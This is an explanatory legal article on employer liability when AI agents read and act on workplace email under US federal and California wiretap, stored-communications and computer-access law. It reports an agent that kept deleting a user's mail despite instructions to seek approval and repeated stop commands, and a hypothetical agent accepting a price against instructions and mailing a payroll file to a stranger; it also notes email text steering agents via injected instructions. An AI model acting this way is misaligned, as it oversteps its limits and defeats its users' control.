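# AI Agents That Read Employees' Email: Employer Liability and Workplace Law

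## What an inbox agent does and whom it affects

An inbox agent is AI software that can read a mailbox and act on what it reads, for example by sending, forwarding, deleting or reporting a message, without a person approving each step. Microsoft and Google now build these functions into their office software. In April, Microsoft's *Copilot in Outlook* (GauravSareen, 2026) announced "agentic experiences" for the company's email program. The technology news site IT Brief reported that the new tools help users find messages that need a response, prepare follow-up drafts and create inbox rules. In September, Google (2026) added a step to its workflow tool, Workspace Studio, that automatically sends replies in existing email threads.

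An employer that installs this software faces legal questions about what the software reads and what it does. An office mailbox holds messages from customers, colleagues and strangers, who may not know that software processes what they write. Someone must also take responsibility when the software makes a promise, sends a file to a stranger or records a judgment about an employee. The answers differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and often depend on technical details, such as who granted the access, where copies of a message end up and whether a person approved the reply.

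### One message, from permission to action

The software cannot open anything until someone grants it permission, and the kind of permission determines how much it can see. Microsoft offers two kinds. A delegated permission lets an app act for one signed-in user and open only what that user could already open. An application permission lets an app work under its own identity with nobody signed in, and can give it access to data across the whole organisation. For example, an app with the application permission "Mail.Read" can read every user's mail, according to the security company Push Security. Employees can often approve delegated access to their own data unless company policy stops them, but only senior administrators can approve application permissions.

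Permissions also differ in what they let the software do. For Gmail, Google lists separate "scopes" for viewing messages, for sending them, and for reading, composing and sending together. The broadest scope also allows permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. A much narrower one shows only labels and headers, not the message body. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do the job, so the scopes an employer approved are a fair record of what it allowed the software to do. The request for approval goes to the employee who holds the account or to an administrator, not to the people who wrote the messages.

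Next, the software fetches the message. An employee's request can start this, or it can start automatically on a schedule or after an event such as the arrival of new mail. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes the event version in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. A trigger registers the event and sends the agent a short message about it, called a payload, with any instructions the builder has added. The software can also fetch much more than one message. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, draw on a company's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, so that users don't have to supply the background themselves. Administrators choose which of these sources the system can use.

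The fetched text then goes to a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act by itself, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*; other software has to use its output to send or delete an email. The model and the surrounding software may come from different companies. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks across email, calendar and files, lists two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, which is Microsoft's "subprocessor", a supplier that handles data for another supplier. According to Microsoft, the customer's data stay within Microsoft 365 and do not train the underlying models.

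An email can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, so an outsider can steer the software. Microsoft tested Cowork for this weakness, partly by trying to make it send mail to unintended recipients.

An inbox agent leaves records, some of them in places an employer might not look. Microsoft 365 Copilot stores users' prompts and its responses in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Copilot also keeps "memories", facts it saves to personalise later answers, in a hidden subfolder of the user's contacts. Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory that came from it, and legal holds, the settings a company uses to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, do not cover memories. The audit log records the time, the user and the application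 but not the words, so anyone who later wants to know what the assistant wrote about a worker has to search the mailbox itself.

Finally, the agent acts on the messages. In Outlook, Microsoft lets Copilot archive, delete, move or junk messages on a typed command, and it asks for confirmation only when the command affects more than five of them. Sending has a stronger safeguard, because Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for approval. But the user can choose "Don't ask again", which lets similar actions in the same conversation go ahead without a prompt, and Microsoft's preview documentation also describes an "Approve All" button for multiple pending requests. Once a user has chosen "Don't ask again" for email, Cowork is an inbox agent in the full sense, at least until the conversation ends. Google lets an employer's administrators require a user's approval when an automated reply may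 share data outside the organisation.

Telling an agent to ask before acting can also fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and instructed it to seek approval before acting. It began deleting her email anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Yue attributed this to the instruction dropping out during "context compaction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the model's working space fills up in a long session, and the software compresses earlier text so that it can continue. Yue suspected that the size of her inbox had triggered the compaction, and many office mailboxes are also large.

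### Three ways into the mailbox

The simplest set-up is an assistant in one employee's account. Cowork, for example, works within the employee's existing permissions, shows its steps on screen, and stops when she cancels. Google's comparable product, Gemini Spark, is a personal agent that runs around the clock. Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes" actions such as sending email. The employee gives the instructions, but the employer has usually chosen the product and its settings.

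A company can instead run one agent across all its mailboxes. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains that an administrator enters the app's identification number, lists the scopes and clicks "Authorize". The app can then open every user's data "without requiring their consent", and an employee may never see a screen that mentions it. Microsoft's application permissions can give an app equally broad access, although Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions for software that uses one of its special agent identities. In Copilot Studio, the triggers that start an agent when an event occurs run on the credentials of the person who built it, so colleagues who use the agent may reach information that only the builder had the right to open. Microsoft reminds builders of this before they publish.

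In the third set-up, an employee connects an outside tool to a work mailbox without the employer's permission. IT departments call the wider practice of using unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". Where company policy lets staff approve delegated access, connecting a tool takes only a few clicks. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that workers give AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases. Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* summarises a survey by the security firm BlackFog, in which about 51% of respondents said they connect AI tools to other systems without IT approval, and 21% thought their employer would overlook unapproved tools as long as the work arrived on time. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports on a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, which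 found that between one-fifth and one-third use AI outside the IT department's control.

These figures need some caution because Okta and BlackFog sell security products, and neither the 51% nor Lenovo's range is specific to mailboxes. They make it likely that a good number of employers have an inbox agent they do not know about, but they are not enough to estimate how many.

### The four parties

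The *employer* owns or rents the mail system and, except in the third set-up, decides to give the agent access. The *account holder* is the employee whose mailbox the agent can open. A *correspondent* is anyone else, inside or outside the company, whose messages are in that mailbox, such as a client, a job applicant or a colleague. The *vendor* supplies the agent or the model behind it, and a product like Cowork involves at least two vendors.

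A worker who emails a colleague is both the account holder of her own mailbox and a correspondent in the colleague's. Turning the agent off in her own account therefore does not stop it from reading her message in the colleague's mailbox. Messages also describe people who did not write them, such as someone accused in a complaint.

### Where the rules come from

A *statute* is a law that a legislature has passed. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a statute that California passed in 2025 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's nearest equivalents are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which each state must write into its own law.

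*Case law* is the body of courts' decisions. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, while a trial court's ruling is often not final. Baker McKenzie describes an early example in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent and won an order against the agent before trial, but the order went on hold pending an appeal.

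Regulators publish *guidance* on how they interpret the laws they enforce. Courts can disagree with it, but it is a good indication of what an investigator will ask. Some of their publications are more tentative. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes its report on agentic AI as "early thoughts".

The *Restatements* are unique to the United States. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, writes them to organize the rules that courts have developed case by case. A Restatement's rule becomes law only when a court adopts it, but American courts cite the Restatements often. Each covers one field, such as contracts, agency or torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the injured person can claim money).

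### Two meanings of "agent"

In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to change them in pursuit of an objective. Riedl and Desai use a similar definition, but note that the field has not settled on one. The OECD's definition, which Baker McKenzie quotes, adds that such systems act "with a degree of autonomy". An inbox agent fits both definitions.

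Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a legal agent and another person, the *principal*, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A purchasing manager who places orders for a company is a legal agent. The manager owes the company loyalty and may not, for instance, buy goods for $9,000, bill the company $10,000 and keep the difference. Software does not agree to anything, and a court cannot fine it or order it to repay money. Riedl and Desai warn against equating AI agents with legal agents for this reason, although they think designers of AI agents can learn much from agency law. Whether software could ever qualify as a legal agent is disputed.

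The law of agency also defines *authority*, the power to act for the principal. *Actual authority* comes from the principal's instructions, including what the agent can reasonably take them to imply. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail. If the principal has named no carrier, the agent may pick one. If the principal has set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority, whatever the private instructions were.

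These distinctions mattered less for chatbots, because legal disputes over chatbots mostly concern content. Baker McKenzie argues that agents bring AI under laws written for conduct, including those on agency, contract, tort and computer access.

### The running example

A company of 400 people has staff in California, New York and Madrid. It has bought an inbox agent from a vendor, and an administrator has given the agent access to every employee's mailbox. Among the messages it reads are these:

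- a thread between a client and the employee who looks after the client's account;
- a note from a worker to a colleague about organising over pay;
- a complaint of harassment that an employee has sent to her line manager;
- a supplier's offer to sell at a stated price.

The agent then does three things without prior approval from anyone at the company. It labels a worker "disengaged" because of the tone of her email, accepts the supplier's price against its instructions, and sends a payroll file to the wrong person outside the company.

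The example is invented, but vendors are familiar with its functions and failures. Google (2025) lists sentiment analysis, which automatically grades the mood of a text, among the uses of its workplace agents. Microsoft warns customers not to use Cowork where it could have a consequential effect on someone's employment. Microsoft's evaluators also check whether Cowork misreads what a user wanted, and they count an email sent to the wrong recipient as a failure.

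## Interception and unauthorised access under US federal law

Three US federal statutes determine whether an inbox agent may read mail. The Wiretap Act protects messages in transmission, the Stored Communications Act protects messages that a mail service is holding, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised entry into computers. All three create crimes and also let private parties sue. Congress wrote them decades before AI agents existed, so courts must rely on older cases about telephones, mail servers and web browsers.

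### The Wiretap Act, element by element

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to email in 1986. Its central prohibition is section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), which applies to anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication, tries to, or procures another person to do so. Section 2510, *Definitions*, defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device.

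The definition of a "person" covers individuals and organisations but not software, so a court would look for intent in what the employer and the vendor meant the software to do. The claimant need not show a bad motive. The Senate committee behind the 1986 amendments explained that people act intentionally when they act on purpose, whatever their reason. An administrator who authorises an agent to read all incoming mail intends that reading, even if the aim is only to speed up replies. If a software fault opened a mailbox that the administrator had excluded, intent would be much harder to prove.

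An agent that reads message bodies acquires their contents, which include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The narrow Gmail permission that shows only labels and headers mostly avoids acquiring contents, because Congress removed the identities of the parties from the definition in 1986. Subject lines are a likely exception, since they convey what a message is about. Contents can be acquired without a human reading them. In 2013 Lucy Koh, a federal trial judge in California, allowed Gmail users and people who had written to them to proceed with a suit over Google's automated scanning of email for advertising.

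The device element is also easy to meet. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax officer secretly set up a rule in his supervisor's Outlook that forwarded her mail to him. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the computers involved as devices and upheld his conviction.

Transmission is the difficult element. Most courts require the message to be acquired while it is in transit, although Congress did not include this requirement in the definition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, takes the same position, using the term "contemporaneous acquisition".

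The statute's history supports this reading. When Congress rewrote the definitions in 1986, it included stored messages in the definition of "wire communication", which covers telephone calls, but not in the definition of "electronic communication", which covers email. In *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service* (1994), the Fifth Circuit inferred from this difference that reading an email already in storage is not interception. Congress removed the storage wording for telephone calls in 2001, so the same rule now applies to voicemail. Courts also point out that Congress passed a separate statute for stored messages in 1986, with lighter penalties, and would have had little reason to do so if reading stored mail already counted as interception.

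An agent that opens last week's mail on request is therefore not intercepting anything. An agent that starts automatically when a message arrives is a closer case, and the answer depends partly on where the suit takes place:

- In *Szymuszkiewicz*, a computer copied each message within about a second of its arrival, and the Seventh Circuit considered that contemporaneous.
- In *United States v. Councilman* (2005), prosecutors accused an executive at a rare-book listing service of having software copy its customers' incoming mail before delivery. The First Circuit in Boston let the case proceed, although the messages were in temporary storage at the moment of copying.
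- In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, acknowledged that mail systems store messages briefly along the way. It concluded that Congress had knowingly given even those messages the weaker protection.

An agent that filters mail before delivery would thus meet the test in the First Circuit and probably in the Seventh, but perhaps not in the Ninth. An agent that fetches each message a moment after it is delivered has a better defence everywhere, though *Szymuszkiewicz* shows that a gap of a second may not be enough. The employer can avoid most of this dispute by having the agent read delivered mail on a schedule or when the employee asks.

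### Provider, ordinary course and consent

Even a clear interception can be lawful. The provider exception and the ordinary-course exclusion are in different sections of the Act and have different tests, although summaries often merge them under a name such as "business use".

The provider exception, in section 2511, protects an officer, employee or agent of a company whose facilities carry the message. "Agent" has its legal meaning, so it could cover a vendor that works for the mail provider. The person must be acting in the normal course of the job, and the activity must be a "necessary incident" to running the service or to protecting the provider's rights or property. Scanning for viruses easily qualifies. A search for whoever leaked a payroll file probably does too, if the employer runs its own mail system. Neither grading the mood of a worker's email nor drafting a reply to a supplier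 helps to deliver the mail.

The ordinary-course exclusion in section 2510 comes earlier in the analysis. It removes certain equipment from the definition of a device, so using that equipment is not interception. One branch covers equipment that a subscriber or user, such as an employer, uses in the ordinary course of its business. The other covers equipment that the communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its own business. Both branches refer to a "telephone or telegraph instrument, equipment or facility", a phrase that fits a language model poorly.

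Courts have nevertheless extended the provider branch to internet companies. In *Hall v. EarthLink* (2005), the Second Circuit applied it to a company that kept receiving mail for an account it had closed. Koh read it more narrowly in the Gmail case and required the scanning to be connected to transmitting email. For the subscriber branch, the best guide is still a telephone case, *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), in which the Eleventh Circuit allowed an employer to listen to a personal call only long enough to learn that it was personal. Software that reads every message in full and saves a summary could not satisfy that rule.

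Consent is the employer's strongest protection. Section 2511 permits an interception when one party to the communication has given prior consent, so the account holder's consent is enough even if the correspondent doesn't know about the agent. Several states require consent from every party. The account holder's consent also helps a mail host such as Google, because another part of section 2511 bars companies that serve the public from disclosing to outsiders a message that is still in transmission, unless the sender or a recipient consents.

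An administrator's click on "Authorize" does not amount to the employee's consent. To show consent, an employer usually relies on a written policy and the employee's continued use of the system. The policy's wording matters because, as the First Circuit explained in *In re Pharmatrak* (2003), a party can consent to the interception of only some communications, or only part of one. An employee who has accepted security scanning has therefore not necessarily agreed to a daily assessment of her tone.

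Consent is also no defence if the employer intercepts the email to commit a crime or tort. The interception itself doesn't count, so the claimant has to identify a separate crime or tort that the employer intended, such as blackmail.

Anyone whose messages are unlawfully intercepted can sue under section 2520. The court may award actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages, whichever is greater. Statutory damages are $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater. The court can add punitive damages and legal fees. If all 400 employees in the running example proved a violation and each received $10,000, the company would owe $4 million before any claims from the people they corresponded with. The actual total would probably be lower, because most appeals courts that have considered the point let a judge refuse statutory damages altogether. The maximum criminal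 penalty is five years in prison, with fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012).

### The Stored Communications Act

Most of what an inbox agent reads is already in storage. Section 2701 of the Stored Communications Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a communications facility without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and thereby obtains a message in "electronic storage". It also applies if they alter the message or prevent authorised access to it, which matters for software that can delete mail.

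"Electronic storage" covers only temporary storage on the way to delivery and storage by the mail service for backup. Courts disagree about whether a message that the recipient has opened and left on the server is a backup. The Ninth Circuit in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) and the Fourth Circuit in *Hately v. Watts* (2019) protected such messages. In *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), a supervisor had read a former employee's personal Gmail on a company phone she had returned, and a federal court in Ohio protected only the messages she had not yet opened.

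The most important exception for employers in the Stored Communications Act covers conduct authorised by the provider of the service. Unlike the provider exception in the Wiretap Act, it does not require necessity. The leading case is *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003). Nationwide suspected Fraser, who sold its insurance, of disloyalty and searched its own server for his email. The Third Circuit found no interception, because the messages had already arrived, and no violation of the Stored Communications Act, because Nationwide administered the system that held them. On that reasoning, the Act does not stop an employer from searching its own mail server for almost any purpose, or presumably from having software do it.

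The law treats an employee's personal webmail differently, even on an office computer. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a New York gym suspected that former staff were setting up a competitor. One of them had left his Hotmail login details saved on a work computer. The gym's owner used them to enter the account, found the former employee's Gmail password there, and read his Gmail too. The gym's policy denied staff any privacy on its equipment, but the court held that it did not authorise anyone to access messages stored on Microsoft's and Google's servers. The judge compared the saved password to a house key left at the front desk, and said that finding the key would not give someone permission to search the house.

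*Fraser* is harder to apply now that many companies rent their email from Microsoft or Google. Nationwide was plainly the provider of its own system. A company that uses Microsoft 365 looks more like a customer, which carries a risk under *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008). In that case, the company that ran a text-message service for a city's police officers gave the city transcripts of an officer's messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had broken the Act because the city was only the subscriber and the officer had not agreed. The Supreme Court later reversed a separate constitutional ruling but left this one in place.

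An employer with hosted email can reasonably argue that the host has authorised the access, because Microsoft and Google give administrators control over company accounts and offer tools for connecting outside software. The exception covers conduct that the provider authorises, whoever carries it out, so it should also protect an outside vendor that reads mail on the provider's authority. It does not protect the vendor for conduct beyond that authority. A vendor that kept the messages to train its own model without permission could not rely on the employer's decision to let it summarise them.

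Under section 2707, a successful claimant recovers actual losses and the violator's profits, with a minimum of $1,000, and can also receive punitive damages and legal fees. Courts disagree about whether a claimant with no actual loss can recover the minimum. *Van Alstyne v. Electronic Scriptorium* (2009) was another case about an employer who read an employee's personal email. The Fourth Circuit refused the minimum without proof of actual loss but allowed punitive damages and fees. In a later ruling in the *Pure Power* case, the New York court awarded statutory damages without proof of actual loss.

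### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The CFAA is the main federal law against hacking. A private claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a restricted folder, but not by using information they are allowed to access for an improper purpose.

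AI agents complicate authorisation because the person who permits the access and the company that supplies the software are different parties. This raises the question of whether a user's permission to enter an account extends to the software and its maker. Amazon brought the leading case on this against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity sells a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon inside a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to do so.

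Perplexity argued that the customer's permission was enough. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney provisionally disagreed. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia.

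On August 4 the court cancelled the injunction and held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed the computers itself, they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission extends to the software.

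The result depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Rijo reports that the clearest account came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and its allies.

That detail allowed the court to distinguish its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. It kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop, and the court held it liable. In *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers. The firm says it is still an open question how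 the law applies to agents that contact another company's servers directly.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, as FindLaw reported. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back before the trial court with no injunction in force. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon alleges that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the judges. If Amazon proves that those servers did contact its own, it will undermine the factual basis of the August decision. Amazon can also sue for breach of contract, since the Ninth Circuit left websites free to restrict agents through their terms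 of service.

Many inbox agents are built differently from Comet. An agent that uses Google's or Microsoft's programming interface typically runs on a vendor's servers, which fetch mail directly from the mail host, so the vendor could not easily argue that only the user had accessed the mail. The vendor has a better argument that its access was authorised, because Google and Microsoft built these interfaces for outside software and issue the credentials needed to use them, whereas Amazon objected to Comet from the start.

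The CFAA has no statutory damages. A claimant who relies on the $5,000 loss can recover only economic losses, such as the cost of investigating the access, and can also ask for an injunction. The statute therefore offers little to an employee who has suffered harm to their dignity but no financial loss.

### The three set-ups under the three acts

The table gives the likely position for each way of connecting an agent to an office mailbox.

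| Set-up | Wiretap Act | Stored Communications Act | CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant in one employee's account | Low risk: she is a party to the messages and has chosen to use it | Low risk: she and the employer both authorise the access | Low risk, for the same reason |
| One agent across all mailboxes | The main risk, if it copies mail on arrival and employees have not consented | Low risk on the employer's own server, less certain with hosted email | Low risk: the employer controls the accounts |
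| A tool that an employee connects without permission | Low risk for her own mail | Low risk for her own mail, higher for a shared mailbox | Unsettled, especially for the vendor |

The low ratings for the single assistant are based on it staying inside the office mailbox. Some assistants work through the browser and can see any page the employee has open, which may include her personal Gmail. If she asks for help with a personal message, she has authorised the access. But if the employer has set the software to collect text from every open page, the facts begin to resemble *Pure Power*, where a policy about company equipment did not protect the employer from liability.

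For the company-wide agent, much depends on the employees' consent. In the running example, the woman who wrote the harassment complaint and the manager who received it both work for the company, so valid consent from either would defeat a federal interception claim by the other. Valid consent from the employee who looks after the client's account would likewise defeat a claim by the client, because that employee is a party to the client's messages. But if the company's policy never mentioned the agent, or mentioned only virus scanning, perhaps nobody in either exchange consented. The company would then have to argue that its agent read the messages only after delivery.

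An employer may have its own claim when an employee connects an outside tool to her mailbox, but a CFAA claim against the employee is unlikely to succeed. She was entitled to open the mailbox, and after *Van Buren* an improper purpose doesn't make that access a violation. The vendor is more exposed, particularly if its servers keep fetching mail after the employer has told it to stop, as Power Ventures did with Facebook. The employer's claim is weaker if the ban appears only in the staff handbook, because the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts and policies count under the CFAA or only technical barriers do. An employer that wants to rely on the CFAA should therefore block the connection in its administrator settings and tell the vendor in writing to stop.

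## Consent of the other people in the conversation

An employee can consent to an inbox agent by accepting a staff policy, but a client or friend who writes to her hasn't accepted that policy. Under *one-party consent*, the federal rule, her agreement is enough. Under *all-party consent*, everyone in the conversation must agree before an outsider intercepts it. *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Weil, gives New York and Colorado as examples of one-party states. California requires everyone's consent, and Weil compares the laws of Florida and Massachusetts to California's.

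The stricter rule also affects mail between colleagues. For the harassment complaint in the running example, the company needs consent in California from the woman who wrote it, her manager, and anyone they copied in.

An employer cannot avoid California's all-party consent rule by basing the account manager in New York. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia, a one-party state, recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. The California Supreme Court applied California law but refused damages for past calls because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule. Twenty years later, an employer would have a much weaker basis for that excuse.

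### Sections 631 and 632

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967. Its main wiretapping provision, section 631 of the California Penal Code, prohibits four things:

1. tapping a telephone or telegraph wire, or connecting to it without authorisation;
2. reading a message in transit, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of all parties;
3. using information obtained in either of those ways;
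4. aiding, employing or conspiring with someone who does any of this.

The second clause matters most for email. It also covers messages "being sent from, or received at" a place in California, which a court could read to include mail at the moment it arrives. But courts often apply the federal rule that the reading must happen during transmission, so an employer whose agent reads delivered mail on a schedule has much the same defence as under the Wiretap Act.

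Section 632 of the Penal Code (2024) prohibits recording a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances suggest that any party wants it kept between them, but not if the parties could reasonably expect to be recorded. Unlike section 631, section 632 applies to people who record their own conversations. It poses a serious risk for software that records meetings and a smaller one for software that reads email. In the 2013 Gmail case, Judge Koh let the section 631 claim proceed but dismissed the section 632 claim, reasoning that people who send email know the recipient can easily keep and forward it.

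Under section 637.2 of the Penal Code, an injured person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. She does not have to prove any actual loss.

The first version of California's Senate Bill 690 would have protected businesses from many of these suits by exempting technology used for "a commercial business purpose" from sections 631 and 632, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The legislature passed a much narrower bill in August 2026. It ends private suits against businesses only for website and app claims under a different section, which covers tools that log addressing information, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA*. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reported that the governor signed the bill and urged legislators to go further.

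### Who counts as an eavesdropper

Section 631 does not treat a party to a conversation as an eavesdropper on it. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to others, and a California appeals court found no violation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen on an extension while she spoke to her ex-husband. The Supreme Court of California allowed the ex-husband's claim against the listener, even though the woman had invited the listening. The court objected to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

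A company is normally a party to its business email, because a client who writes to her account manager is writing to the company. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping* reports that the court rejected a claim against the pizza chain Papa John's over software on its own website because the company was a party to the communications. An employer has a weaker claim to be a party when an employee's friend writes to her about the weekend.

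The vendor is a separate company, so courts have to decide whether its software resembles the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*. The answer also affects the employer, because some courts have held a party liable under the fourth clause for helping an outsider eavesdrop, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631*.

### The tool test and the capability test

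*Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the model for treating software as the party's own tool, an approach lawyers also call the "extension" test. Noom, which sells a weight-loss programme, used software from another company, FullStory, to replay visitors' keystrokes and clicks on its website. The court dismissed the claim because FullStory merely stored the data for Noom to analyse, and nobody alleged that FullStory had used the data itself. The argument for this test is that a company may record its own conversations, so it should be allowed to use another company's software to do it.

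The wording of section 631 counts against treating a vendor as an outsider only when it uses the data. The second clause prohibits reading a message and the third prohibits using what was read, so the third would add almost nothing under that interpretation. Judge Charles Breyer made this argument in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), and pointed out that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener intended to do with the information.

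Breyer proposed a different test, under which a vendor is an outsider if it has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, even if it never does. The court in *Ambriz v. Google* adopted this test in February 2025, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The case concerns Google software that transcribes customer service calls and suggests replies. Google's terms allowed it to use the data for its own purposes if the business customer agreed, and the court inferred from this that Google had the technical ability to do so.

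Six months later, another judge took the same approach in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. ConverseNow's voice assistant takes telephone orders for Domino's, and the company's privacy policy said it used the information to improve its products and advertisements.

The capability test protects people who cannot check what a vendor does with their words after collecting them. But it is very broad, since almost any cloud service that can process a message could also reuse it. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a federal court in Washington state relied partly on the lack of evidence that Amazon's call software was incapable of other uses, which comes close to putting the burden of proof on the vendor. The test still has limits. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a court applied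 it in 2023 and found the complaint inadequate because the plaintiffs had not shown that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its customer. The claim survived in 2024 after the plaintiffs added details about AI training.

The rulings for the plaintiffs in *Ambriz*, *Taylor*, *Gladstone* and *Yockey* all denied motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Breyer did dismiss *Javier*, because it was filed too late.

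Plaintiffs have done worse when they had to produce evidence. In 2025 Breyer himself ruled against the plaintiff in *Torres v. Prudential* because the vendor had not read the communications in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a case about the chat feature on a shoe company's website (Mayer Brown, 2025). The evidence there showed at most that the vendor could read the messages. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* suggests that this ruling undermines claims based only on a vendor's ability to read messages.

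*Gutierrez* doesn't change the capability test, though. Courts use that test to decide whether the vendor is an outsider, and the claimant must still prove that the outsider read something in transit. With an inbox agent, the reading is easy to prove because the employer bought the software to read mail, so the parties would mostly dispute whether it happened in transit.

### The suits over Gemini and meeting assistants

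*Thele v. Google* is the case most relevant to inbox agents because it concerns AI that reads email. Two Google users sued in November 2025, alleging that Google had switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The complaint said Google could exploit "literally every email and attachment" in users' Gmail accounts (Insurance Journal, 2025). The plaintiffs relied on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), the Stored Communications Act, California's computer-access statute and privacy rights (Holland & Knight, 2026).

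Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit on July 7, 2026, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The plaintiffs lacked *standing*, which requires anyone suing in federal court to show a concrete injury. The defence lawyer Wen explains that they had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything it actually read. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could protect themselves by turning the feature off. But the case continues. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

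A client suing over an employer's agent would have a stronger case on both points. She cannot turn off a feature in someone else's mailbox, and a saved summary of her message would show that the software had read it.

*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025), an article in a student law journal, argues that many claims based on what a vendor could do will fail for lack of standing. It relies on *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit found no injury from routine tracking of a website visitor. But that tracking collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private, whereas a harassment complaint is plainly private.

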